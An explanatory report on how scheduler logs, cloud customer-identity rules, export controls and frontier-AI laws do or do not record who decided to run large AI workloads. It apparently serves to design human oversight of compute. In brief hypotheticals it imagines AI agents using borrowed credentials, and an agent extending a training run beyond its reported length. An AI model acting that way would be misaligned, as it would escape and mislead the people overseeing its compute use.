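# Workload initiation and approval records as evidence of human direction over compute

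## What do workload records show, and why look to them for human direction?

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in chip-hours or in operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps by a chip. During training, a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers over weeks or months until the model does well on its training data. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both run as workloads, which are jobs of any size on computing hardware, down to a five-minute test on one chip.

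An initiation record shows which account or credential started a workload, and when. An approval record shows that someone with authority allowed it, before or during its run. Companies keep these records for ordinary reasons such as billing and fault-finding, but they also bear on human direction, the degree to which human choices, and not only human signatures, determine how compute is used. Human direction is harder to take for granted now that AI agents, systems that act over many steps with little or no human input, start and run more of the work.

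The biggest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision typical of training. At 40 per cent of that peak, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips running for about a month. Such runs account for only part of AI developers' compute use. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

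### From chip purchase to running job

The records of a large training run begin with a purchase order for chips or a cloud contract. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a provider rents out processing, storage and networking, and the customer runs its own software on them. The contract and invoices identify the legal customer, the quantity and the price. The provider also has basic technical data on how its hardware is running. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these data are probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to estimate the compute consumed. The provider can't see finer details, such as which training data the customer used, unless it has direct access to the customer's code and data. The billing data do not show who inside the customer's organisation wanted the run.

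Inside that organisation, managers divide the capacity among teams. This leaves a budget line, a planning document or meeting minutes, which are the records in the sequence most likely to contain reasons.

Engineers then turn the budget into a quota, a ceiling that software enforces. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two clusters at Meta where each project's allocation caps the number of GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) its group of users can use. *DeepShare* (2026) profiles a smaller university cluster of 219 GPUs, split into 12 groups with fixed monthly quotas. Groups there used up their quotas in bursts, after which chips sat idle, and GPU utilisation averaged 19.8 per cent over the week measured. A quota entry is therefore evidence of how much a group was permitted to run, but not of what it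 ran or whether it ran anything.

A researcher or a program next submits the job to a scheduler, the software that assigns waiting jobs to machines. *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (2025) calls the scheduler Slurm "the de facto foundation for modern GPU clusters", and Meta's two clusters also use it. Slurm's accounting entry is a typical initiation record. It can include the user name, the account the job ran under, the submission and start times, the full command used to submit it, the resources requested and the number of restarts, according to SchedMD's manual page for *sacct*, the command that prints these entries.

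The Slurm manual lists more than a hundred fields, and none is for an approver. A site can record an approval in a free-text comment, but staff can change it afterwards. The job status field can include the identifier of the user who cancelled the job, so a standard Slurm entry is better evidence of who stopped a job than of who allowed it. Most approvals are recorded elsewhere, in a ticket, a code review or a message thread, and somebody has to match them to job numbers.

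The number of jobs explains part of this. Users of the two Meta clusters submitted on average 7,200 and 4,400 jobs a day. At one minute per job, reading every request would occupy about two dozen people full time. In practice, a person approves a project or a quota, and the jobs under it run without further sign-off. A reviewer could check the largest jobs individually, because jobs on about 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1 per cent of the total, but this would cover only 12 per cent of the GPU resources used.

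Running a job creates more entries, many of them without any human action. Meta's clusters limit a job to seven days and may interrupt it after two hours to make room for others. When a failed hardware check ends a job, the system automatically requeues it under the same job number. A training run of several weeks can therefore span several job records, as Kokolis and colleagues point out. Slurm also resets the submission time at each requeue, and by default the command prints only the latest entry. An investigator who relied on that default could mistake an automatic restart after a hardware failure for the original launch of the run.

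### Owner, starter and decider

Who owns the hardware, who started the job, and who decided that it should run? A single record rarely settles all three.

Ownership is the easiest to estimate from outside. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, though Epoch AI estimates that each was using more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a data centre may belong jointly to a technology company and outside investors, or serve as collateral for a loan, and that Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it on to its own customers. When capacity is re-rented in this way, the chip's owner may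 not know whose model is running on it.

The owner of a computer, the account that submits a job to it and the person who decided on the job can all be different. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to provide Anthropic with the entire capacity of its Colossus 1 data centre, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Suppose an automated pipeline submits a training job there as soon as an earlier one finishes. SpaceX owns the machines, and the scheduler's entry shows a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. But a research director at Anthropic made the decision to train the model, at a planning meeting three weeks earlier.

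If an AI agent had instead written the plan and the director had accepted it unread, the ownership papers, the scheduler's entry and the minutes could all be word for word the same, even though the director would not have decided anything of substance.

### Why the decision matters

For many purposes, a workload record only needs to identify the customer and the account. Heim and colleagues want providers to keep records so that governments can connect usage to real-world actors and reconstruct events after an incident. Interest in recording the decision to run a workload comes from a different argument, about how people might lose influence over AI without anyone seizing it.

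Kulveit and co-authors made that argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which the machine-learning conference ICML also accepted under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they depended on human labour and participation. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute, competition pushes organisations to use it, and that dependence weakens. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Losses in one domain then make losses in the others harder to resist. The process does not require a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a machine rebellion, and the paper holds that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not be enough to stop it.

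People can keep their official positions after losing their influence. Politicians would still pass laws, but AI systems would have drafted those laws and explained them to the politicians. In the paper's words, "humans would nominally maintain sovereignty". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes an end state in which people keep formal authority but have no effective influence. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Temporary delegation does not meet that condition, so a log full of jobs that agents started would not by itself be evidence of permanent disempowerment.

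The main objection is that owners and office-holders would keep their power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a long and admittedly rough online essay, accepts that most people could lose influence once their labour has no market value. But it argues that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. The leaders of a few states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of trouble, a strong motive to stay in charge, and few enough rivals to bargain with. Power would therefore concentrate among humans, unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their developers did not intend. The essay guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might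 be a good thing, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

Much of this dispute depends on the difference between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over what happens. The objection assumes that whoever holds formal authority will keep real authority, but a title can outlast control. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, though the King has almost no say in the rates. This example is weak evidence, however, that people who want to keep control can lose it unnoticed. English kings did not lose their powers that way, since Parliament's side beheaded one and a revolution drove out another.

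Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that the gradual scenarios include only the feedback that reinforces a loss of control and omit the feedback that would check it, such as organised resistance and open conflict. If he is right, some of that resistance should also be visible inside companies, in refused requests, cancelled jobs and reduced quotas.

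Compute is a sensible place to look for such traces because building AI takes a great deal of it, and whoever directs its use has a large say in which models exist next year. AI agents now carry out a growing share of AI research, which involves choosing and running experiments. (Anthropic has published an estimate of the share its own model leads.) *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts three outward signs of careless delegation: machines initiate a rising share of decisions, humans intervene substantively less often, and humans approve proposals without re-examining them. For software operations, it suggests measuring the fraction of actions that AI tools initiate and the rate at which humans override them. A developer could compute the same two figures for its training jobs and experiments, provided its records distinguish a person from a program and a refusal from a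 technical failure.

The indicator would be useful even if the objection is correct. If power became concentrated among a few humans, records that trace back to real decisions would help identify those people.

### A ladder of five rungs

Records differ in how close they come to a decision. The table lists five levels, from the company named on the contract to the judgement behind the job, using the invented Colossus job as an example.

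| Rung | What an investigator learns | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal customer | Which company or individual holds the contract for the capacity | Anthropic |
| Account | Which project or billing unit the job ran under | The research team's account |
| Credential | Which login, key or token the system accepted | The pipeline's service account |
| Person | Which human used the credential, or set up the program that used it | The engineer who built the pipeline |
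| Considered decision | Who examined the plan and could have refused it | The research director, if the director read it |

Each kind of record belongs on the highest rung of this ladder that it reliably establishes. A cloud contract establishes the legal customer. A Slurm entry gives the account and a user name, so it establishes only the credential unless the organisation can prove who or what was behind that login. This is harder to prove when agents use their own credentials or borrowed ones.

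Identifying a person more reliably does not help show that the person made a considered decision. A company can know exactly when its director clicked "approve" and still not know whether the director had opened the plan. An approval without an examination that could have led to refusal is a rubber stamp, and most logs record it in the same way as a real approval.

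## What do customer-identity rules for cloud providers record?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which banks have long followed, require a business to establish and record who its customers are. In cloud computing, such rules produce evidence about the legal customer, the first rung of the ladder, and about whoever owns or controls that customer. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. In November 2026 it introduced an export rule that requires operators of overseas data centres to find out whether their big customers are owned by companies based in China or certain other countries.

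### From hackers to training runs

The 2024 proposal originated in Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to address hacking, not AI training. Foreign attackers were renting American servers under temporary registrations, using them for theft or espionage, and moving to new servers before investigators caught up. Foreign resellers made the attackers harder to trace because they might keep no record of their own customers. The order therefore directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring providers of rented computing (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign customers.

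Section 4.2(c) of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Section 4.2(d) extended the identity checks to foreign resellers. The Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, combined this order with the earlier order on identity checks in a draft regulation, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

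The Bureau had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation withdrew the instruction behind the training-run report and the reseller checks, but the 2021 order, which contains the instruction to verify foreign customers, remained in force. The draft is still useful because it details what officials thought they needed to know about a customer's training run.

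### What a provider would keep on file

The draft takes in nearly every kind of rented computing, from a free trial to a whole physical machine. Each provider would write a Customer Identification Program, meaning its procedures for collecting, checking and storing customers' details. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have to obtain:

- the customer's name, including every name under which a business trades
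- an address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or the address of a virtual currency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- for a company, the jurisdiction of its incorporation and the names of its beneficial owners

The provider would also record the internet protocol (IP) addresses used to access or administer the account, with the date and time of each connection. The Bureau left out national identification numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome to collect and unnecessary for establishing identity.

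The IP log is the only item on this list that gains entries as the customer uses the service; the others describe the customer at sign-up. Each entry records a network address and a time. An engineer and a program in the same office can share an address, so the log may not be enough to tell them apart.

Only foreign customers would go through verification. A provider would first collect enough information to judge whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are "U.S. persons", a category that includes citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under US law. If they all are, the remaining duties would not apply. Otherwise, the provider would have to form "a reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity, through documents, other methods or both. The draft lets the provider choose the method according to the risks of its business, but requires it to decide in advance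 when it will refuse, restrict or close an account that it can't verify.

This leaves out much of the activity that matters for human direction over AI. In the invented Colossus job, Anthropic, a US company, rents compute from another US company. Unless Anthropic had a foreign beneficial owner, the provider would have nothing to verify and no training run to report.

Providers would keep the identity records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. The Bureau chose this period to give law enforcement time to request the records after an attack. The period is short for a study of who directed a model's development. A customer could finish a training run, close the account and still be selling the model when the provider deletes the records. If the customer keeps using the account, the two-year period does not begin.

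### The owners behind the customer

An investigator learns little from a company's name alone if the company exists only to rent chips. The draft therefore requires providers to look for beneficial owners, whom it defines as individuals who exercise "substantial control" over a customer or own or control at least 25 per cent of it.

The ownership test can produce at most four names, and often would produce none. Suppose five investors each hold 20 per cent of a newly formed company that rents several thousand GPUs. No one reaches 25 per cent, so the provider has to ask who exercises substantial control. The Bureau did not settle what "substantial control" means and asked commenters for help. The company's registered director might be a local agent with no control over the computing, while the real sponsor holds a small stake and controls the company through a loan. A careful provider might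 find the sponsor, but would depend heavily on what the customer disclosed. The draft requires procedures for customers to report new beneficial owners and for providers to recheck the information periodically.

Because a beneficial owner is by definition an individual, the file would usually contain a person's name. The name identifies someone who has a stake in or controls the customer, but it does not show who used the credential that started a job or who considered whether the job should go ahead. A founder with a 30 per cent stake, for example, is a beneficial owner even if they left the business years ago and have never heard of the job.

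Resellers put another company between the provider and the user. An American reseller would count as a provider and have the same duties, although it could adopt its supplier's identification program. A provider with foreign resellers would have to ensure that each ran its own program, and certify those programs to the Commerce Department every year. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

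If asked, the provider would have ten days to hand over a copy of a reseller's customer-identification program. That document describes the reseller's procedures but doesn't list its customers' names, which would normally stay abroad with the reseller. The Bureau did not know how many chains of resellers existed or how long they were. It could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers treat it as a business secret, so it assumed that about half of US providers had at least one.

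### The training-run report, field by field

Section 7.308 of the draft deals directly with AI workloads. A provider would have to report whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction by or for a foreign person that does or could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. The draft left the technical definition of such a model to later notices. Executive Order 14110 had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations.

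"Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it from a deliberate effort not to find out. In one of the draft's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own computing service. The American company must report if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will spend the credits on training a model of this kind. In another example, a training run at first looks too small to count. The duty to report begins when changes to the training procedure, or new findings about the model's abilities, give the provider reason to think the model will qualify.

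The provider would have to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction, or of learning of it. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to its American provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The initial report would contain the following.

| Field | Contents | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, address, jurisdiction, beneficial owners up to the ultimate one | Who holds the contract and who stands behind it |
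| Origin | Places from which the training request comes | A location |
| Payment | Card, account, transaction or wallet details | Where the money came from |
| Contact and access | Email, telephone, IP addresses with dates and times | How the customer reached the account |
| Size | Estimated number of operations | The planned scale of the run |
| Dates | Anticipated start and completion | The planned period |
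| Training practices | General information, including the model of the main AI chips | The hardware and something of the method |
| Security | Policies for storing and protecting the model's weights (its learned internal numbers); serious breaches in the past four years | How well the customer guards the result |

The reported size and dates are forecasts. The draft's definition of a transaction includes a proposed one, so a provider might file before any computation started. The provider would have to correct a report that was "inaccurate when filed", but an honest forecast that later proved wrong was arguably not inaccurate when filed. The draft does not require a routine final report of the actual number of operations and end date. If an AI agent extended a 30-day run to 60 days because the results looked promising, the government's file could still show 30 days unless the Bureau asked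 a follow-up question.

No field records who inside the customer's organisation authorised the run. The email address and telephone number might lead to that person, or only to a shared contact point such as a purchasing department's mailbox. The draft comes closest in a provision about new accounts, which would require a provider to gather more information about the individuals connected with the account, "including signatories", when ordinary checks fail or raise doubts. But a signatory signs for the account, and someone else may decide to train a particular model two years later.

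Elsewhere in the same document, the Bureau would make specific people responsible for the provider's paperwork, but it would not require anyone at the customer to answer for the decision to train the model. Each provider would have to supply the name, title, email address and telephone number of the person who manages its identification program. A provider seeking an exemption from the identity checks would need a separate program against abuse of its services, approved by its board, a board committee or a designated senior manager. Whoever files a training-run report must certify that it is true, correct and complete.

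That makes sense for a rule meant to trace hackers, but it matters more when the question is whether humans directed the compute. A company in London might rent 20,000 GPUs from an American provider. In one case, its research committee argues for a month over what to train and rejects two plans before choosing a third. In another, an AI agent drafts the plan, books the capacity within a budget the committee approved in January, and starts the run. The provider's report, including the payment details, would be the same in both cases.

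The Bureau asked commenters what else the reports should include, and it estimated that an average report would take 20 minutes to prepare. A line for the approving officer's name and the date of approval would have added very little work. It would have recorded only formal authority, but investigators would at least have known whom to interview.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years, export controls restricted shipping advanced chips to China but not renting out the same chips in a third country. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. The Bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014.

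The new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the shipping restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the US administration's official term for artificial intelligence.) The regulation, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which means that it applies while the Bureau is still collecting comments.

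The rule's central provision is a new section of the export regulations, 15 CFR 744.24. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

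Under the 2026 test, a Singaporean subsidiary with a local address and director still counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen. Because the test depends on where a company has its head office, a data centre could apply it without learning anyone's name, whereas the 2024 draft would have required identifying the individuals who own or control a customer.

#### How much compute is "significant"?

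The threshold is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Using Nvidia's published 16-bit speeds for three of its chips, the threshold converts as follows.

| Chip | Peak speed (trillions of 16-bit operations a second) | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
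|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | About 5,000 | About 2,400 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 36,000 | About 330 |

760 H100s is a small number by the standards of the largest developers. Colossus 1 has 220,000 GPUs, almost 300 times as many. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to customers who could not realistically carry out a training run of the size Executive Order 14110 covered.

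The TPP threshold applies to the capacity that a data centre makes available, whatever the customer does with it. A limit expressed in operations applies to a particular run, so somebody has to add up the work. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s exceeds the TPP threshold even if it leaves them idle, and one that rents 700 stays under it even if it keeps them busy around the clock. An operator can check compliance from its contracts and inventory without looking at any workload.

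The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. This prevents an operator from staying under the limit by placing 700 H100s in each of ten linked buildings. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether the rule would count those sites together, and whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese and other affected customers from the rest. Because the definition depends on how sites are connected, a customer that rented 700 H100s from each of two unconnected operators would apparently stay below the threshold at both, and neither operator's records would show the total.

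#### What the data centre has to find out

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers closely and check whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. If, after the chips have arrived, a data centre begins to provide significant compute to a company owned or controlled in this way, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer needs a licence at that point. A licence could also become necessary if a Chinese group buys an existing Malaysian customer. A data centre therefore has to track changes in its customers' ownership and keep a running total of the capacity that the affected customers hold.

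Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold when the Bureau published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The Bureau will decide licence applications case by case.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. This exemption is the only part of the rule that depends on the customer's purpose. To rely on it, an operator needs some reason to believe that the chips are ranking videos and not training a language model, and a head-office address doesn't provide one.

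A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. This part also relies on headquarters location, because it exempts companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent if the Bureau receives certain reports.

The resulting files should be good evidence of which corporate group benefits from a block of chips. A cloud contract is weaker evidence because the name on it may belong to a shell company. The files don't show how the group decides what to run. They would list a Chinese headquarters both for a company whose directors choose every large experiment and for one that has left the choice to AI agents.

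### Would identification work?

The most developed case for KYC rules aimed at advanced AI is *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim. It proposes that the US government set a compute threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers, and adjust it as the technology changes. Above the threshold, providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim considered this more precise than controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and suspend access at any time, whereas an exporter has little power over a chip it has already sold. They also hoped the reports would warn governments of sudden advances in AI and help officials build expertise.

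The 2024 draft followed this model only in its training-run report. Its identity checks, which would apply to every foreign customer, however small, attract most of the objections. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already heard the main objections in 2021, when it requested comments on the first executive order and received 21.

Some commenters expected the rules to fail because malicious actors could evade identity checks, an argument that is persuasive mainly for small rentals. An attacker who needs one server for a week can use a stolen card and somebody else's passport, and may be gone before the provider notices. Hiding behind a stolen identity is harder when renting 100,000 chips for a month. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and the provider will have met the people who negotiated the contract. At that scale,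 a shell company with real money is the more serious risk, and the outcome depends on how well the provider traces ownership.

Another complaint was cost, which the Bureau itself estimated at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the Bureau did not know how many firms the rule would affect. The low figure starts from about 25 large providers. The high figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though the Bureau conceded that most of them probably don't resell cloud services. It expected the checks on an average customer to take 20 minutes, let small resellers use their supplier's program, and offered exemptions to providers with good defences against abuse, though these would not cover the training-run report. It could not quantify the benefits. If the purpose were only to identify the customers behind very large training runs, most of this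 expense would be unnecessary, which supports Egan and Heim's preference for a high threshold.

Commenters also raised European and Californian privacy law. The Bureau replied that the information it wanted was either unprotected or covered by existing exemptions, and the draft would limit access to staff who need it. This addresses the legal concern better than the practical one, which is that providers would hold payment details and timed connection logs for many harmless foreign customers so that the records are available for a few harmful ones.

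The last main objection was that foreign customers would leave for foreign clouds. Commenters raised it against the draft's "special measures", which would let the Secretary of Commerce bar certain foreign persons, or customers from certain countries, from American services. Before using these measures, the Secretary would have to consider whether they put US providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. The draft made leaving easier in one respect, since it did not count the foreign subsidiaries of American providers as providers. The 2026 rule closes off much of this route for the companies it targets, because it applies wherever the chips are. A Chinese developer that moves from an American cloud to a Malaysian one meets the same threshold if the Malaysian data centre depends on chips that US export law covers.

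### Developers with their own data centres

All these duties assume that one company supplies compute and another uses it. Under the 2024 draft, a customer is someone who contracts with a provider for an account. A developer that trains its own model in its own data centre signs no such contract, so no provider checks its identity, logs its connections or reports its run. A landlord who only owns the building doesn't have to report the run either. In one of the draft's examples, a company trains a model for a foreign client on equipment in a third firm's building, and the company doing the training must report it.

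The export rule covers somewhat more, because a company headquartered in China already needed a licence to receive advanced chips for its own data centre in any country. Neither rule covers an American developer using its own hardware in the United States.

This exception is large. The five technology companies that hold most of the world's AI compute rent much of it out, but they also use some to build and run their own models. For that work, a government has to get even the facts a cloud provider could supply, such as a run's size and dates, from the developer.

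## What do reports on large training runs reveal, and which runs escape them?

The US government began collecting such facts from developers under section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, the October 2023 order that also led to the draft rule for cloud providers. Section 4.2(a) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly trained model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

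Until the Department of Commerce could write a technical definition, section 4.2(b) applied interim thresholds of 10^26 operations to most models and 10^23 to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Biological models are much smaller than chatbots, but they might still help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A cluster was covered if it stood in a single data centre, had a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

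### How long does it take to reach 10^26 operations?

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed completes about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a hundred thousand of them complete 4 × 10^19. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 2.5 million seconds, or just under 29 days.

The same hundred thousand chips have a combined peak of 10^20 operations a second, which was the order's threshold for reporting a cluster. In about a month, a cluster of that size could train a model just large enough to require a report.

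| Operations | Where this is a legal line | Chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2023 order, biological data (revoked) | 69,000 | 7 hours | 42 minutes | $140,000 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 6.9 million | 29 days | 3 days | $14 million |
| 10^26 | 2023 order (revoked); California | 69 million | 289 days | 29 days | $140 million |
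| 10^27 | None | 690 million | 8 years | 289 days | $1.4 billion |

These thresholds count an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that switched to 8-bit training could reach 10^26 operations in about two weeks on the same chips. The export rule's TPP measure corrects for this.

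### The quarterly reports proposed in 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security first gathered the information through a mandatory survey, sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models. That September it proposed regular reporting in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The requirement would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations (including their foreign branches), and to any individual in the United States.

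They would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the 10^20 threshold, or if they planned to do either within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have listed everything planned up to 15 October. The proposal left out the lower threshold for biological data. It also raised the network speed in the cluster definition to 300 gigabits a second and no longer required the machines to be in one building.

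The notice was only an email identifying the planned activities. The Bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions had to cover the company's training activities and how it protected them, who owned and held the model's weights, the results of red-teaming (testers deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and other matters of safety, reliability and national security. A company with nothing left to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying the Bureau.

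The proposal covered training runs for models meant only for internal use as well as for models the company meant to release. It did not require a named officer to authorise the run or to certify the answers. Under the general heading of safety, the Bureau could have asked who had approved a run, but it did not have to.

The Bureau had the legal power to go much further. The preamble in the Federal Register (2024) cites the Defense Production Act as the scheme's legal basis. That law lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence, including by inspecting a company's books and records and taking sworn testimony from "any person". In principle, an official could have required a research director to explain under oath how the company chose a particular run. But the Bureau said it wanted to know whether the defence industry could obtain safe and reliable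 models, which gave it little reason to question individuals.

The proposal, like the cloud rule, was still a draft when the order was revoked in January 2025. The revocation ended the interim thresholds and the instruction to collect reports from developers and cluster owners. It did not change the Defense Production Act.

### Does reinforcement learning count?

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Developers may also fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples.

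A measure that covers only pretraining misses much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this point about pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested basing limits on AI development on this score, but it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

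Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 1 × 10^25 to have an older model write practice material for the new one.

| What the rule counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| Each stage as a separate run | 7 × 10^25 for the largest | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
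| Both stages and the practice material | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

The 2024 proposal defined training to include reinforcement learning, but its threshold applied to a "training run", and it was unclear whether a company should add the stages together. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward a single total. The EU's AI Act also counts the compute used to generate practice material.

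Even under California's wording, the developer has some choice about what to count. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning may go into producing the attempts, which is technically inference. If three quarters of the 4 × 10^25 went into attempts, and the developer counted only the updates to the model, its total would fall to 8 × 10^25. The law refers to "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes the attempts, but an outsider could not tell which method the developer had used without seeing its records.

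### The laws now in force

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force in California since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must include the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. It need not include the number of operations, the training dates or the location of the hardware, even though the size of the training run determines which models need a report.

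The law covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and by default send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. They must also explain how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company. That decision comes after training, and no provision requires a named officer to authorise or certify the training run. The law does require large developers to share employees' anonymous safety complaints with officers and directors every quarter, so a director might learn of a run through a complaint even if nobody had asked the board to approve it.

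New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and colleagues, credits California's law with inspiring the other two. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses the 10^26 threshold. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for complying with their safety protocols. Those personnel would not necessarily decide which models the company trains.

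The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also keep technical documentation, including the number of operations and the training time, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. European officials can therefore learn more about a training run than Californian officials can. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users.

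The EU rules are weaker on internal use, because they mainly concern models that a provider places on the European market. The Act's recitals exclude a company's own model if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that runs a developer's experiments is hard to classify under this test, because customers never use it but the product they use may depend on its work.

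The AI Act also doesn't require a named person to approve a run. Its voluntary code of practice for developers comes closest, since signatories must assign responsibility for managing systemic risks to suitable people, such as a head of research. An investigator could interview that person, but they may not be the one who decided to train the model.

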